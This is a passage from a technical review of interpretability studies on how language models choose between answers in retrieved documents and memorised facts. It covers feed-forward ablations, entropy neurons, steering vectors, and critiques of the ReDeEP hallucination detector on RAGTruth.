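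The models gave the memory answer more often when the question used a picture. The table shows the percentage of memory answers for the three models and three kinds of fact that Paraselli and colleagues then used to study the models' internals.

| Model | Occupation, name | Occupation, picture | Building's country, name | Building's country, picture | Artist, name | Artist, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
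| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 | 60.7 | 21.8 | 34.8 | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 | 24.6 | 2.2 | 83.0 | 5.6 | 37.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.9 | 77.2 | 88.8 | 98.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |

They then ablated the FFNs of five neighbouring layers at the tokens of the name or picture, sliding this window through the network. To measure preference, they subtracted the log-probability of the context answer from that of the memory answer. This difference is $-\Delta$ extended to answers of several tokens. With pictures, the largest shift towards the document came from removing early FFNs in Qwen and Gemma, and those around layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. With names, removing FFNs had much less effect.

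The proportion of replies that matched neither answer stayed fairly low. It rose in Ministral, but the pattern was the same when Paraselli and colleagues excluded those replies, so the models seem to have moved from one answer to the other. The clearest shifts came from windows of five and eight layers. With smaller windows, Gemma moved slightly towards memory on the picture questions, which suggests that a few FFNs there support the document's answer.

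FFNs mattered less for named entities because the document had already changed the FFNs' outputs. When the name's tokens could not attend to the document, answers shifted towards memory. This shift mostly disappeared once Paraselli and colleagues restored the FFN outputs at those tokens to their values from the normal run. Attention therefore affected the answer mainly by changing the later FFNs' outputs. Fewer than 10% of the replies in the masking experiment matched neither the document's answer nor the memorized one.

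With pictures, the model seems to attend to the document too late. It needs several layers to recognise what a picture shows, and by then the early FFNs have begun to recall facts about it. To test this, Paraselli and colleagues took the picture's state from a late layer, in a run without the conflicting document, and inserted it into the first layer. The model could then compare an already recognised entity with the document, and the rate of answers from memory fell to near the rate for names.

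They also reversed the situation by replacing the name in the document with a picture ("The entity pictured is located in Tokyo"). Questions that used a name now produced more memory answers. In Qwen and Gemma, removing early FFNs at the name shifted the answer strongly towards the document, which it had not done before. Memory answers became rarer when the document and question used the same picture, but this effect was weaker when they used different pictures of the same entity.

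The mechanism doesn't explain every result. For birth years, removing FFNs did not shift the answer towards the document, whether the question used a name or a picture. The models rarely gave the remembered year anyway, so there was little to suppress. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference between names and pictures on most facts, apparently because attention to the document weakened recall in both cases. Ministral still gave the memory answer for 89% of buildings when the document was text and the question used the building's name. The prompt also instructed the models to use both the document and their own knowledge, so a memory answer is reasonable.

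These results support a role for FFNs in producing the memory answer, but the FFNs involved are in early or middle layers, whereas the two-part account attributes it to late ones. They act at the entity's own tokens, where Geva and colleagues found that models recall facts about a subject. In this experiment, the FFNs recall facts as usual, and the outcome depends on whether attention to the document changes that recall in time.

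### Neurons that lower confidence

An FFN can affect the choice between two answers without storing either of them. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons in the final FFN. A neuron is one key-value pair of the layer, and entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These neurons write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero, so they barely change any token's score directly. But they make the residual vector larger, and the normalisation step before the unembedding divides the vector by its size, so all the scores shrink together.

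If an entropy neuron makes that divisor $k$ times larger, the gap between the two answers becomes

$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta}{k}.$$

With $\Delta = -1$ and $k = 2$, the new gap is −0.5. "Warsaw"'s share of the two answers' combined probability drops from 73% to 62%, but "Warsaw" still has the higher score. An ideal entropy neuron can only change the size of the gap, while a fact-recall neuron can change the sign of $\Delta$ because it raises the score of one specific answer.

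To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated entropy neurons while holding the normalisation divisor fixed. The ablation then had much less effect on the model's predictions, whereas fixing the divisor made no significant difference when they ablated randomly chosen neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) also supports the mechanism. Ablating three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the model's prediction loss by only 0.1%.

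Entropy neurons matter to context use because copying activates them. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once. When they capped a single neuron at its average activation from the first copy, entropy during the second copy fell by up to 70%. Disabling induction heads made the same neuron less active. They interpret the neuron's activity as hedging, which makes the model slightly worse when the copied word is right but prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

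The link between induction heads and entropy neurons also appears when models answer from documents. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in three models, which usually made the entropy neurons less active. Ablating the entropy neurons themselves made the models more confident. A correct answer copied from a document can therefore look uncertain, because the heads that copy it also activate neurons that spread out the probabilities.

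Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons influence the choice between memory and context. Each prompt states something false and then repeats the sentence up to the answer, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". For each fact, they used three false answers to which the model assigned very low probability. They set the entropy neurons, at most 0.2% of the neurons in the final FFN, to their average activation and classified each answer as matching the context, the model's memory or neither. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of the same number of neurons.

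Ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than ablating about 91% to 99% of the random sets did, depending on the model. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. However, ablating them changed the source on no more than 1% of the prompts in any model. In the table below, the first column of figures covers all prompts, and the others give the percentage of each kind of answer that became context answers.

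| Model | Source changed | Neither to context | Memory to context | Memory to context, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

If entropy neurons preserved the memory answer, ablating them should turn memory answers into context answers. Only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B did this happen more often than when random neurons were ablated. In the other three models, ablating random neurons did it more often, and answers that had matched neither source switched to the context answer at a higher rate than memory answers did. The equation for $\Delta'$ shows why the effects are so small. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's highest-scoring token, and rescaling all the scores doesn't change which token that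 is. An answer can switch only when two candidates are nearly tied and the neuron's small direct effect reverses their order.

The results also depend on the value that replaces the neurons' activations. In Llama-3-8B, using the average changed the source of 0.5% of answers, while using a value near the top of the neurons' usual range changed 99.5%. In GPT-2, using the median changed 0.2%, and using the most common value changed 93.8%. The two large changes probably reflect general damage to the model.

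### Steering between copying and recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to control the choice itself, by adding a vector to the residual stream. They built a set of 7,642 items covering 27 kinds of fact, with relevant and irrelevant sentences that contain the same false answer. For example, one sentence says that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. Its counterpart says that the Americas have become a popular source of heirloom seeds. At a given layer and position, they averaged the model's states over each kind of sentence and subtracted:

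$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}.$$

Adding $\alpha v$ with a positive $\alpha$ makes a relevant sentence look irrelevant to the model, which should then rely on memory. A negative $\alpha$ should make it copy from the document. The experiments on Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B added the vector at the subject, the false answer in the document, or the last token of the prompt.

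Inducing copying took $\alpha = -3$, and restoring recall took $\alpha = +30$. In Gemma, applying the vector at any of the three positions could induce copying with little loss of fluency. Recall returned only when the vector was applied at the false answer, and the text became much less fluent. The tenfold difference is rough because Farahani and colleagues tried only strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 in each direction.

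"Easier" here means that copying needs a smaller push and works from more places, not that steering succeeds more often. With PopQA questions placed before the document, the best layer restored the memorised answer for 66% of items in Gemma, 74% in T5Gemma and 25% in OLMo, while the best rates for inducing copying were 34%, 46% and 15%. When the document came first, the copying rates were only 3%, 21% and 8%.

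The two directions also start from different prompts. To restore recall, Farahani and colleagues used documents that answered the question directly but falsely. To induce copying, they used vague sentences such as "Official logs include the Rome entry", which don't answer the question, so copying from them is a mistake. They also instructed the models to copy an answer from the document if it contained one. The asymmetry may therefore reflect the prompts and instructions as well as the models.

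Farahani and colleagues measured what FFNs contributed to each answer without altering any FFN. When steering restored recall in Gemma, attention to the false answer fell in later layers and attention to the subject rose. The memorised answer then overtook the false one. FFN contributions changed only slightly, and the change was statistically weak. The fact was evidently still available, and the model produced it once attention shifted from the false answer to the subject.

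### Storage, extraction and arbitration

For a model to answer "Warsaw" despite the document, its weights must store the fact (storage), some component must bring it to the position where the model answers (extraction), and the model must choose it over "London" (arbitration). Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) similarly argue, in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, that a model able to follow either the document or its weights on request must extract an answer from each and then decide between them.

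Researchers trained models to obey instructions such as "Ignore the context" and "Only listen to the context", and the best reached 85–95% accuracy. They then kept the document and question the same and looked for differences inside the models between the two instructions. In each model they found a single direction, in one layer, that controls whether the model follows the context or its stored knowledge. The same direction also worked in versions of the models without this training, and on prompts that didn't say which source to use. The stored fact is the same under both instructions, so a model can switch sources without changing what it has stored.

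FFNs could still take part in arbitration. Minder and colleagues searched for the relevant layers by replacing only attention outputs at the last position, so their search could not have found an FFN involved in the decision.

Extracting a fact doesn't determine the model's answer either. *Summing Up the Facts* reports that some heads extract facts about a subject even when the question asks for something else. A head might bring Polish food or the Polish language to the last position along with "Warsaw", and other components then determine which of these the model states. Similarly, a model can extract "Warsaw" from memory and still answer "London".

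Evidence that FFNs store facts therefore doesn't show that they cause unfaithful answers. A model that follows a false document usually still stores the true fact, so storage alone can't explain why a model sometimes ignores the document. Li and colleagues, for example, recovered the memorised answer on most prompts by changing only attention heads. Successes and failures could differ in how strongly FFNs recall the fact, whether heads extract it, or how the model weighs it against the document. The picture experiments support the first possibility in one setting, but they trace the difference in recall to attention.

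Suppressing FFNs could still be a practical way to make a model follow its documents, even if FFNs don't cause the failure. But the model would lose facts needed for other parts of the question, such as who leads a country that the document only names.

None of these three studies directly tests the role of late FFNs in the two-part account. Paraselli and colleagues ablated FFNs at the entity's tokens, Tighidet and colleagues changed a few neurons in the final layer, and Farahani and colleagues only measured FFN outputs. Jin and colleagues zeroed late FFNs and found little effect, but they recorded only the probability of the answer the model was about to give. A direct comparison would suppress early FFNs at "Poland" and late FFNs at the last position in the same model, and report the effect of each on "London", "Warsaw" and all other answers.

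## Annotated hallucinations from retrieval systems

The claim that late FFNs make models ignore their documents rests mainly on a study by Sun and colleagues, which used no planted contradictions. They took responses that a model had written from accurate documents and in which people had already marked the mistakes, and looked for differences inside the model between faulty and sound responses. This avoids the problems of constructed conflicts, such as absurd claims and leftover traces, but loses their main advantage, which is knowing what the model would have answered from memory.

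### Errors in ordinary summaries and answers

The responses come from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 responses from six models that were each given the same 2,965 tasks. In question answering, the model had to answer an everyday question using only three retrieved passages. In data-to-text writing, it described a restaurant or bar from customer reviews and a JSON record, which lists named fields and their values. In summarization, it shortened a news article.

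Two annotators independently marked every span in a response that contradicted the source or had no support in it. Niu and colleagues call such spans hallucinations, which here means the same as context-unfaithful generation. In 91.8% of cases the annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination, and in 78.8% they agreed on the exact spans.

Some hallucinations contradict the source. For example, one article said that most of about 500 injured people had travelled to Kathmandu by road, but a model wrote that a team had airlifted them. Other hallucinations add details the source doesn't support. When a reviewer praised a restaurant's happy hour, a model added that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in question answering.

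Many of these errors do not look like recalled facts. The model probably never learned that restaurant's happy hour and wrote something typical instead. That draws on training in a broad sense, but a closed-book test would not find a stable remembered answer behind it. In another example, a passage says that 3D ultrasounds are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. That range is in the passage, so the model may have copied it from the wrong clause.

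The annotators separately tagged spans that the source did not mention but that might be true, such as the name of a local officer. These are the most obvious candidates for recalled facts, although a false or outdated memory would not get this tag. They make up 13.5% of the 14,289 hallucinated spans, and between 25% and 37% of those in question answering, depending on the model. Another 11.5% of all the spans arose because a model misread an empty field in a business record as "no".

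Hallucination rates varied greatly between tasks. Across all models, 68.6% of business descriptions, 29.1% of answers and about 30% of summaries contained at least one hallucination. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the model that Sun and colleagues studied most closely, the rates were 86%, 52% and 46%, respectively. This imbalance between tasks later had a large effect on the results.

Niu and colleagues collected natural errors because they believed that hallucinations provoked by planted contradictions, including those of Longpre and colleagues, can differ substantially from those in ordinary use. They did not test this, but the happy hour and the ultrasound dates have no obvious counterpart in the Poland prompt.

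### How ReDeEP scores a response

Sun and colleagues' method, ReDeEP, uses one score to choose attention heads, another to measure use of the document, and a third to measure use of memory.

The copying-head score depends only on a head's weights. It approximates a test by Elhage and colleagues, which looks for positive eigenvalues in the matrix of the head's effects on token scores. Finding these eigenvalues takes a lot of computation in a large model, so Sun and colleagues use the matrix's trace to estimate how many are positive. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Each diagonal entry measures how much attending to a token changes that token's own score.

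Sun and colleagues refine this with Gershgorin's theorem, which states that every eigenvalue of a matrix lies in at least one of a set of discs. Each disc is centred on a diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. They count unusually distant points on the discs' edges for each head. They then rank the heads by this count (fewest first) and by the absolute value of the trace (largest first), and add the two ranks.

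The result is a loose measure of copying. A table with eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 has a trace of 7, although only one eigenvalue in four is positive. The ranking also uses the absolute value of the trace, so a head that suppresses copying, with a large negative trace, could rank highly as a copying head.

The External Context Score (ECS) measures how closely the text that a head attends to resembles what the model writes. For generated token $n$ and head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it takes the set $I$ of the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention, averages their vectors from the final layer $L$, and compares the average with the final-layer vector of the generated token:

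$$E_n^{\ell,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n^{L}}{\lVert e \rVert\, \lVert x_n^{L} \rVert}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j^{L}.$$

The score is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A low score can mean that the head attended to the wrong text, or that it attended to the right text but the model wrote something else.

The Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) measures how much an FFN changes the model's prediction. The logit lens gives one distribution over next words, $p$, just before the layer and another, $q$, just after it. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

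$$P_n^{\ell} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{r_v} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{r_v}, \qquad r_v = \frac{p_v + q_v}{2}.$$

The score is zero if the feed-forward network (FFN) layer leaves the prediction unchanged. Sun and colleagues treat any change as memory that the layer has added, because they take FFNs to be stores of knowledge.

ReDeEP then combines the scores over a chosen set of FFNs, $F$, and a chosen set of copying heads, $A$, and averages the result over the $T$ tokens of the response:

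$$H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n}\Big(\alpha \sum_{\ell \in F} P_n^{\ell} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(\ell,h) \in A} E_n^{\ell,h}\Big).$$

A higher $H$ predicts a hallucination. Sun and colleagues describe this as a regression, but they set $\alpha$ to 1 and tuned $\beta$ and the numbers of heads and layers for each model and dataset. On RAGTruth, this version used one head and 10 FFNs for Llama-2-7B, and three heads and 30 FFNs for Llama-3-8B. Those 30 FFNs cover nearly all of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, so they hardly isolate a few late ones. A second version of ReDeEP compares chunks of the response with chunks of the document instead of using single tokens.

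### A worked example

Suppose a 20-token announcement names Novak as a company's new chief executive, but the model learned in training that Reed holds the job. The two tokens the copying head attends to most, 10% of the announcement, have the final-layer vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which average to (0.8, 0.4). If the model generates "Novak" with the final-layer vector (1, 0), the ECS is 0.89. If it generates "Reed" with the vector (0, 1), the ECS is 0.45.

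Now suppose a late FFN lowers the probability of "Novak" from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises that of "Reed" from 0.3 to 0.6, with 0.1 left for other words. The midpoint distribution gives each name 0.45. Both halves of the divergence are then equal, and the PKS is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.45} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.45} \approx 0.051.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the token "Reed" gets $H = 0.051 - 0.2 \times 0.45 \approx -0.04$. If the FFN had not changed the prediction and the model had written "Novak", $H$ would be $0 - 0.2 \times 0.89 \approx -0.18$, so the unfaithful answer, "Reed", scores higher, as intended.

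If the model instead favoured "Reed" before the FFN, and the layer shifted the same amount of probability to "Novak", the PKS would still be 0.051 because the divergence is symmetric. The correct answer would then get $H \approx -0.13$. ReDeEP therefore counts the layer's push towards the document as a sign of hallucination.

### Faulty and sound responses compared

On the RAGTruth training set, 1,006 of Llama-2-7B-chat's 1,024 heads had a higher average ECS in responses without hallucinations than in responses with them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses its documents less when it hallucinates. But if the problem lies in a few copying heads, it is surprising that nearly all heads show this difference. This may be because the ECS formula compares every head's attended text with the same vector, $x_n^L$. When a response closely follows the wording of its source, nearly all heads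 could score higher, whatever they contribute.

The mix of tasks may also contribute. In the whole collection, business descriptions make up 48% of Llama-2-7B-chat's hallucinated responses but 13% of its responses without hallucinations. These descriptions are written partly from a list of field names and values, so even an accurate one may resemble its source less than a news summary resembles the article.

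Heads with a larger gap between sound and hallucinated responses tended to have higher copying-head scores, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation was 0.46 when Sun and colleagues instead used how well each head's ECS tracked the hallucination labels. Copying-head scores therefore account for only about 17% to 21% of the variation between heads in these two measures (the squared correlations).

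Late FFNs had a higher PKS in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues used the name Knowledge FFNs for the late layers whose PKS correlated most strongly with the hallucination labels. The name is therefore based on a correlation with errors, not on a test of what these layers store.

Sun and colleagues also investigated whether a low ECS means that attention missed the relevant text or that the model lost the information afterwards. For hallucinated responses, they split each document into spans and found the span that received the most attention while the model was generating the error. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether that span could reveal the conflict, and the result was positive in 77.5% of cases. They infer that the heads usually attend to the right text and that the model loses the information later, perhaps because copy-suppression heads remove it.

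This evidence is weaker than the percentage makes it look. GPT-4o also received the whole context, the marked error and the annotator's reason for marking it, which could have biased it towards answering yes. Sun and colleagues give no figure for randomly chosen spans, and many spans in a short document may be relevant. A baseless addition, such as the happy hour, also has no correct passage for the heads to attend to.

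### Noise, amplification and correction

To test for causation, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of the 32 highest-ranked copying heads with random numbers, so that each head's attention no longer depended on the text. As a comparison, they did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers. In a separate experiment, they amplified tenfold the output of the five FFNs most closely related to hallucination and compared the result with amplifying FFNs in adjacent layers.

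Annotators had judged some of the responses truthful. Disturbing the copying heads lowered the probability of these responses more than disturbing the comparison heads did, and amplifying the Knowledge FFNs lowered it more than amplifying their neighbours did.

The neighbouring layers match the Knowledge FFNs in network position, but not necessarily in the size of their output or their usual effect on the prediction. Multiplying a layer's output by ten disrupts the prediction more if the layer already has a large effect, and Sun and colleagues selected the Knowledge FFNs using a measure of that effect. The difference from the neighbouring layers could therefore have little to do with memory.

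They also built a correction, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), which computes $H$ for each token as the model generates text. If the score exceeds a threshold, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the Knowledge FFNs. On RAGTruth, it multiplied the heads' output by 5 and the FFNs' output by 0.2. When GPT-4o compared corrected and ordinary responses, it more often judged the corrected one more truthful.

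AARF is closer to the right experiment because it reduces FFN output when the model seems about to hallucinate. But it changes heads and FFNs together, so the improvement could come entirely from the heads. The comparison also wasn't blind, because the instructions to GPT-4o labelled one answer "AARF" and the other "Baseline".

### How well the scores detect errors

Sun and colleagues measured detection with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows results on RAGTruth for the version of their method that scores single tokens and for the best competing method they tested.

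| Model | PKS alone | ECS alone | Both scores | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.709 |

Most of the performance comes from the ECS. Adding the PKS raises the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02, or by 0.04 to 0.10 in the version that compares chunks. On Dolly (AC), a second dataset with accurate documents, the PKS alone did better than the ECS alone for Llama-3-8B. FFN activity therefore provides some information about errors, but the amount depends on the dataset and the version.

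### From a correlation to a cause

These results show that late FFNs change the prediction more in hallucinated responses, and that these responses resemble the attended text less. The two-part account also requires that the model has a remembered answer, that the FFNs push towards it, and that this push causes the error.

The PKS cannot show in which direction an FFN shifts the prediction. It also averages over every token, and RAGTruth responses average more than a hundred tokens, many of which state no fact. An FFN that completes a common phrase therefore counts as using parametric knowledge, just like one that recalls a name.

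A counterfactual set solves this problem because the researcher knows both answers. If the document names Novak and the model answers "Reed" in a closed-book test, one can replace the divergence with $f_\ell$, the layer's term in the sum for $\Delta$. A negative value means that the layer directly pushes the output towards "Reed". If late FFNs override documents, $f_\ell$ should be more negative when the model answers "Reed" than when it answers "Novak" to a similar prompt.

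The causal evidence has a different weakness. Making an FFN's output ten times stronger can turn a good response into a bad one, but this doesn't show that its ordinary output causes bad responses. Testing that would require suppressing the FFN on prompts where the model fails. Constructed conflicts can supply many such prompts, at least for models and wordings that fail often enough.

RAGTruth also does not record what knowledge each model has stored. Sun and colleagues ran a closed-book test, but only on items with truthful responses. When the model could also answer without documents, its ECS was higher and its PKS lower than in hallucinated responses. They describe the hallucinated group as cases where the model lacked the knowledge to answer, but they did not test those cases. A model that lacks the correct answer might still have stored a false one that competes with the document. It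 might also have stored nothing relevant, in which case the FFNs have no fact to inject.

Running the closed-book test on both groups would be a simple improvement. *RAGognizer* (2026) makes a related division, testing detectors separately on contexts that match the model's memory, contexts that contradict it, and questions with no context. All the detectors did much worse without context, where the best AUC was 0.723. If the PKS measures an excess of memory, its values should differ depending on whether the model's memory matches the document.

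Counterfactual datasets can show what late feed-forward layers do when two specific answers compete, but not whether such competition causes a model to invent a happy hour or copy a number from the wrong clause.

### Detecting the task instead of the error

The strongest challenge to ReDeEP's detection results is that they may mostly reflect which task a response belongs to. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) calculated the AUC of the ReDeEP version that scores single tokens, separately for each task.

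| Model | Business descriptions | Answers | Summaries | All tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

The pooled figure is higher than all three task figures for every model. On business descriptions, the Llama-2-7B hallucination score tended to be higher for sound responses than for hallucinated ones.

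Dubanowska and colleagues then built a deliberately naive classifier that marks every business description as hallucinated and everything else as sound. For Llama-2-7B, it reached an AUC of 0.712, close to ReDeEP's 0.733. Its correlation with the labels was 0.449, higher than that of either version of ReDeEP (0.398 and 0.420).

The arithmetic shows how it does so well. The test set has 150 responses for each task. Hallucinations occur in 123 of the business descriptions, 52 of the answers and 51 of the summaries. The naive rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 sound ones (12.1%). For a yes-or-no classifier,

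$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + 0.544 - 0.121}{2} \approx 0.712.$$

A detector can thus reach this level without any information about whether a particular response is accurate. The task is also easy to identify from the model's internal state, since a linear classifier trained on Llama-2-7B-chat's last layer identified the JSON task perfectly.

ReDeEP's settings also transferred poorly between datasets. With Llama-3-8B, its AUC on Dolly was 0.622 when tuned on Dolly but 0.501, no better than guessing, when tuned on RAGTruth. With Llama-2-7B and settings tuned on RAGTruth, its AUC was 0.516 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

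A linear classifier trained on the model's internal states also failed to generalize. With Llama-2-7B, it did better than ReDeEP on every RAGTruth task, scoring 0.690 for answers, 0.656 for business descriptions and 0.638 for summaries, but it fell to 0.514 on SQuAD. Internal states carry some information about errors within a familiar task, but so far that information has not transferred to unfamiliar ones.

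The same problem could affect the mechanistic findings, because Sun and colleagues also pooled the tasks when they compared heads and FFNs. Late FFNs might change the prediction more when a model turns a JSON record into prose, whether or not it makes a mistake. Repeating the comparison within each task would settle this.

### Checking that a score measures use

In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) raised a different objection. Sun and colleagues had shown that their scores correlate with hallucination, but not that the scores measure how much a model uses its document or its memory. Yeh and colleagues proposed two new scores and tested whether each behaves as a measure of such use should.

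Their context score measures how much the model's predictions change when the retrieved documents are replaced with random ones. It is more direct than the ECS because it depends on the documents' effect on the output. Their memory score uses the logit lens to measure how late in the network the final prediction forms, on the assumption that late changes come from memory.

They derived four predictions. The context score should be higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for question answering. The memory score should be higher without documents than with them, and higher for business descriptions than for summaries. All four predictions held in all four models tested. For Llama-2-7B, the t-statistics, which measure a difference relative to its uncertainty, were 79.9, 27.7, 101.2 and 15.4. But with more than 65,000 tokens, even small differences produce large t-statistics.

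These checks are an improvement, but they don't show that the memory score detects memory. Attention heads also write in late layers, so copying a word from the document there would raise the score too. If the score is higher for business descriptions, as predicted, it will also seem to detect hallucinations when tasks are pooled, because that task has by far the most hallucinations. None of the four tests uses a case where the researcher knows that an answer came from memory. A constructed conflict would provide one.

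On RAGTruth, LUMINA's AUC was 0.765 for Llama-2-7B and 0.857 for Llama-2-13B, against 0.727 and 0.806 for ReDeEP in the same tests. The two methods were almost level for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. LUMINA did much better than ReDeEP on HalluRAG, a question-answering dataset, where their AUCs for Llama-2-7B were 0.915 and 0.677. But a simple measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.910, so good detection there did not require separating the document's influence from that of the model's memory.

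### The same measurements in a small Qwen model

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) recomputed both of ReDeEP's scores in Qwen3-0.6b, a 600-million-parameter model. They used FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. FinQA has only one type of task, so the mix of task types that distorts the RAGTruth results cannot explain their findings.

Late FFNs again changed the prediction more in hallucinated responses, although the final layer was an exception. The ECS was again higher in sound responses, and this held for every head. This is the best evidence that ReDeEP's two correlations exist outside RAGTruth. However, an automatic detector and two language models labelled the errors, and Tan and colleagues kept only the 1,852 responses on which at least one of those models agreed with the detector. In addition, a wrong figure about a company's accounts may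 be a misreading or a miscalculation rather than something the model remembered.

Tan and colleagues did not replicate the link with copying heads, finding no correlation between a head's copying score and its ECS pattern in Qwen3-0.6b. They used a simpler copying score based only on the OV matrix, so the different result could be due to the measure as well as the model. The claim that copying heads in particular are responsible has held up less well than the correlation with late FFNs.

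They then trained a classifier on both scores from all heads and layers. Its F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 74.7% on Qwen's own responses. On GPT-4.1 mini's responses, the F1 score was 75.4%, with the classifier still using Qwen's internal states. Yeh and colleagues found something similar with LUMINA, where Llama-2-7B detected errors in Llama-3-8B's responses at least as well as Llama-3-8B did.

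These results are useful in practice but weaken the causal argument. A small model reading GPT-4.1 mini's response doesn't contain the process that caused GPT-4.1 mini's mistake, so its scores can only reflect how the finished text relates to the document. If such scores detect errors equally well in another model's text, their success on a model's own text is little evidence about what caused the errors.

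*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) applied ReDeEP to 645 responses from a new benchmark, TRIVIA+, and suggests that a 13-billion-parameter model's PKS is less informative about text written by other models. Some of the long-context responses received an uninformative default score of 0.5.

### Stronger feed-forward output in correct citations

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) criticises both of ReDeEP's scores. It argues that the ECS covers the whole prompt, so instructions and the user's question dilute the signal from the documents. It also argues that the ECS confuses attention to evidence with attention to the first token, which many heads attend to regardless of its content. Sun and colleagues' formula selects tokens only from the retrieved context, so this objection does not apply to the score as defined. *FACTUM*'s objection to the PKS is stronger,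 because that score depends on the logit lens, which can misrepresent intermediate states.

Dassen and colleagues therefore measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward network adds to the residual stream, without converting the vector into words. They applied this to citations in long reports that Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote from up to 15 documents. A typical sentence ended with a marker such as "[Source: 1]", and the researchers examined the model's state at the digit. Another language model judged whether the cited document supported the sentence, and its judgments were in substantial agreement with those of human assessors.

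In both models, FFN output was stronger for correct citations than for wrong ones. Dassen and colleagues conclude that strong FFN activity can help a model, perhaps by confirming what it has read. In ReDeEP, by contrast, more FFN activity goes with errors.

The two findings may both be true, because they use different measures and concern different errors. A long vector can leave the prediction almost unchanged, while a short one can reverse it. A model also can't remember from training which of 15 newly supplied documents has the number 1, so its choice of digit doesn't involve a conflict between a document and a stored fact. The disagreement does mean that FFN activity can't be treated as a general sign of unfaithful memory. Neither vector length nor the PKS shows which answer the layer favours.

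The new measures detected wrong citations better than the old ones. With logistic regression on the 8-billion-parameter model, the ECS and PKS together reached an AUC of 0.536. Replacing them with the length of the FFN output and a context score limited to the documents raised the AUC to 0.677. Adding two more measures, attention to the first token and the angle between the attention and FFN outputs, raised it to 0.737. The gains were smaller in the 3-billion-parameter model, where the AUC rose from 0.668 to 0.715 with all four measures. The dataset is small, with 107 wrong citations for the larger model and 93 for the smaller one.

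### Heads that retrieve without copying

Summaries and answers rarely repeat their sources word for word, so copying heads may not be the most important ones for using a document. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for heads that help when the answer requires some interpretation. In their example, the text connects a person called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to answer "Yuki" to a question that doesn't repeat the text's wording.

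Their method scores what a head writes. For each position $j$ in the text, it computes how much the head's output from that position raises the score of the correct token $y$:

$$\phi_j = A_{nj}\,\big(x_j W_{OV}\big) \cdot u_y.$$

It then compares the total from the relevant sentence with the total from a passage of the same length elsewhere. Suppose one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention but adds nothing to the score of "Yuki", while another gives it only 8% and adds 1.3. This method picks the second head, whereas a method based on attention would pick the first. The ECS does not reflect what a head writes, because it doesn't use the head's OV weights, so two heads that attend to the same tokens always get the same ECS.

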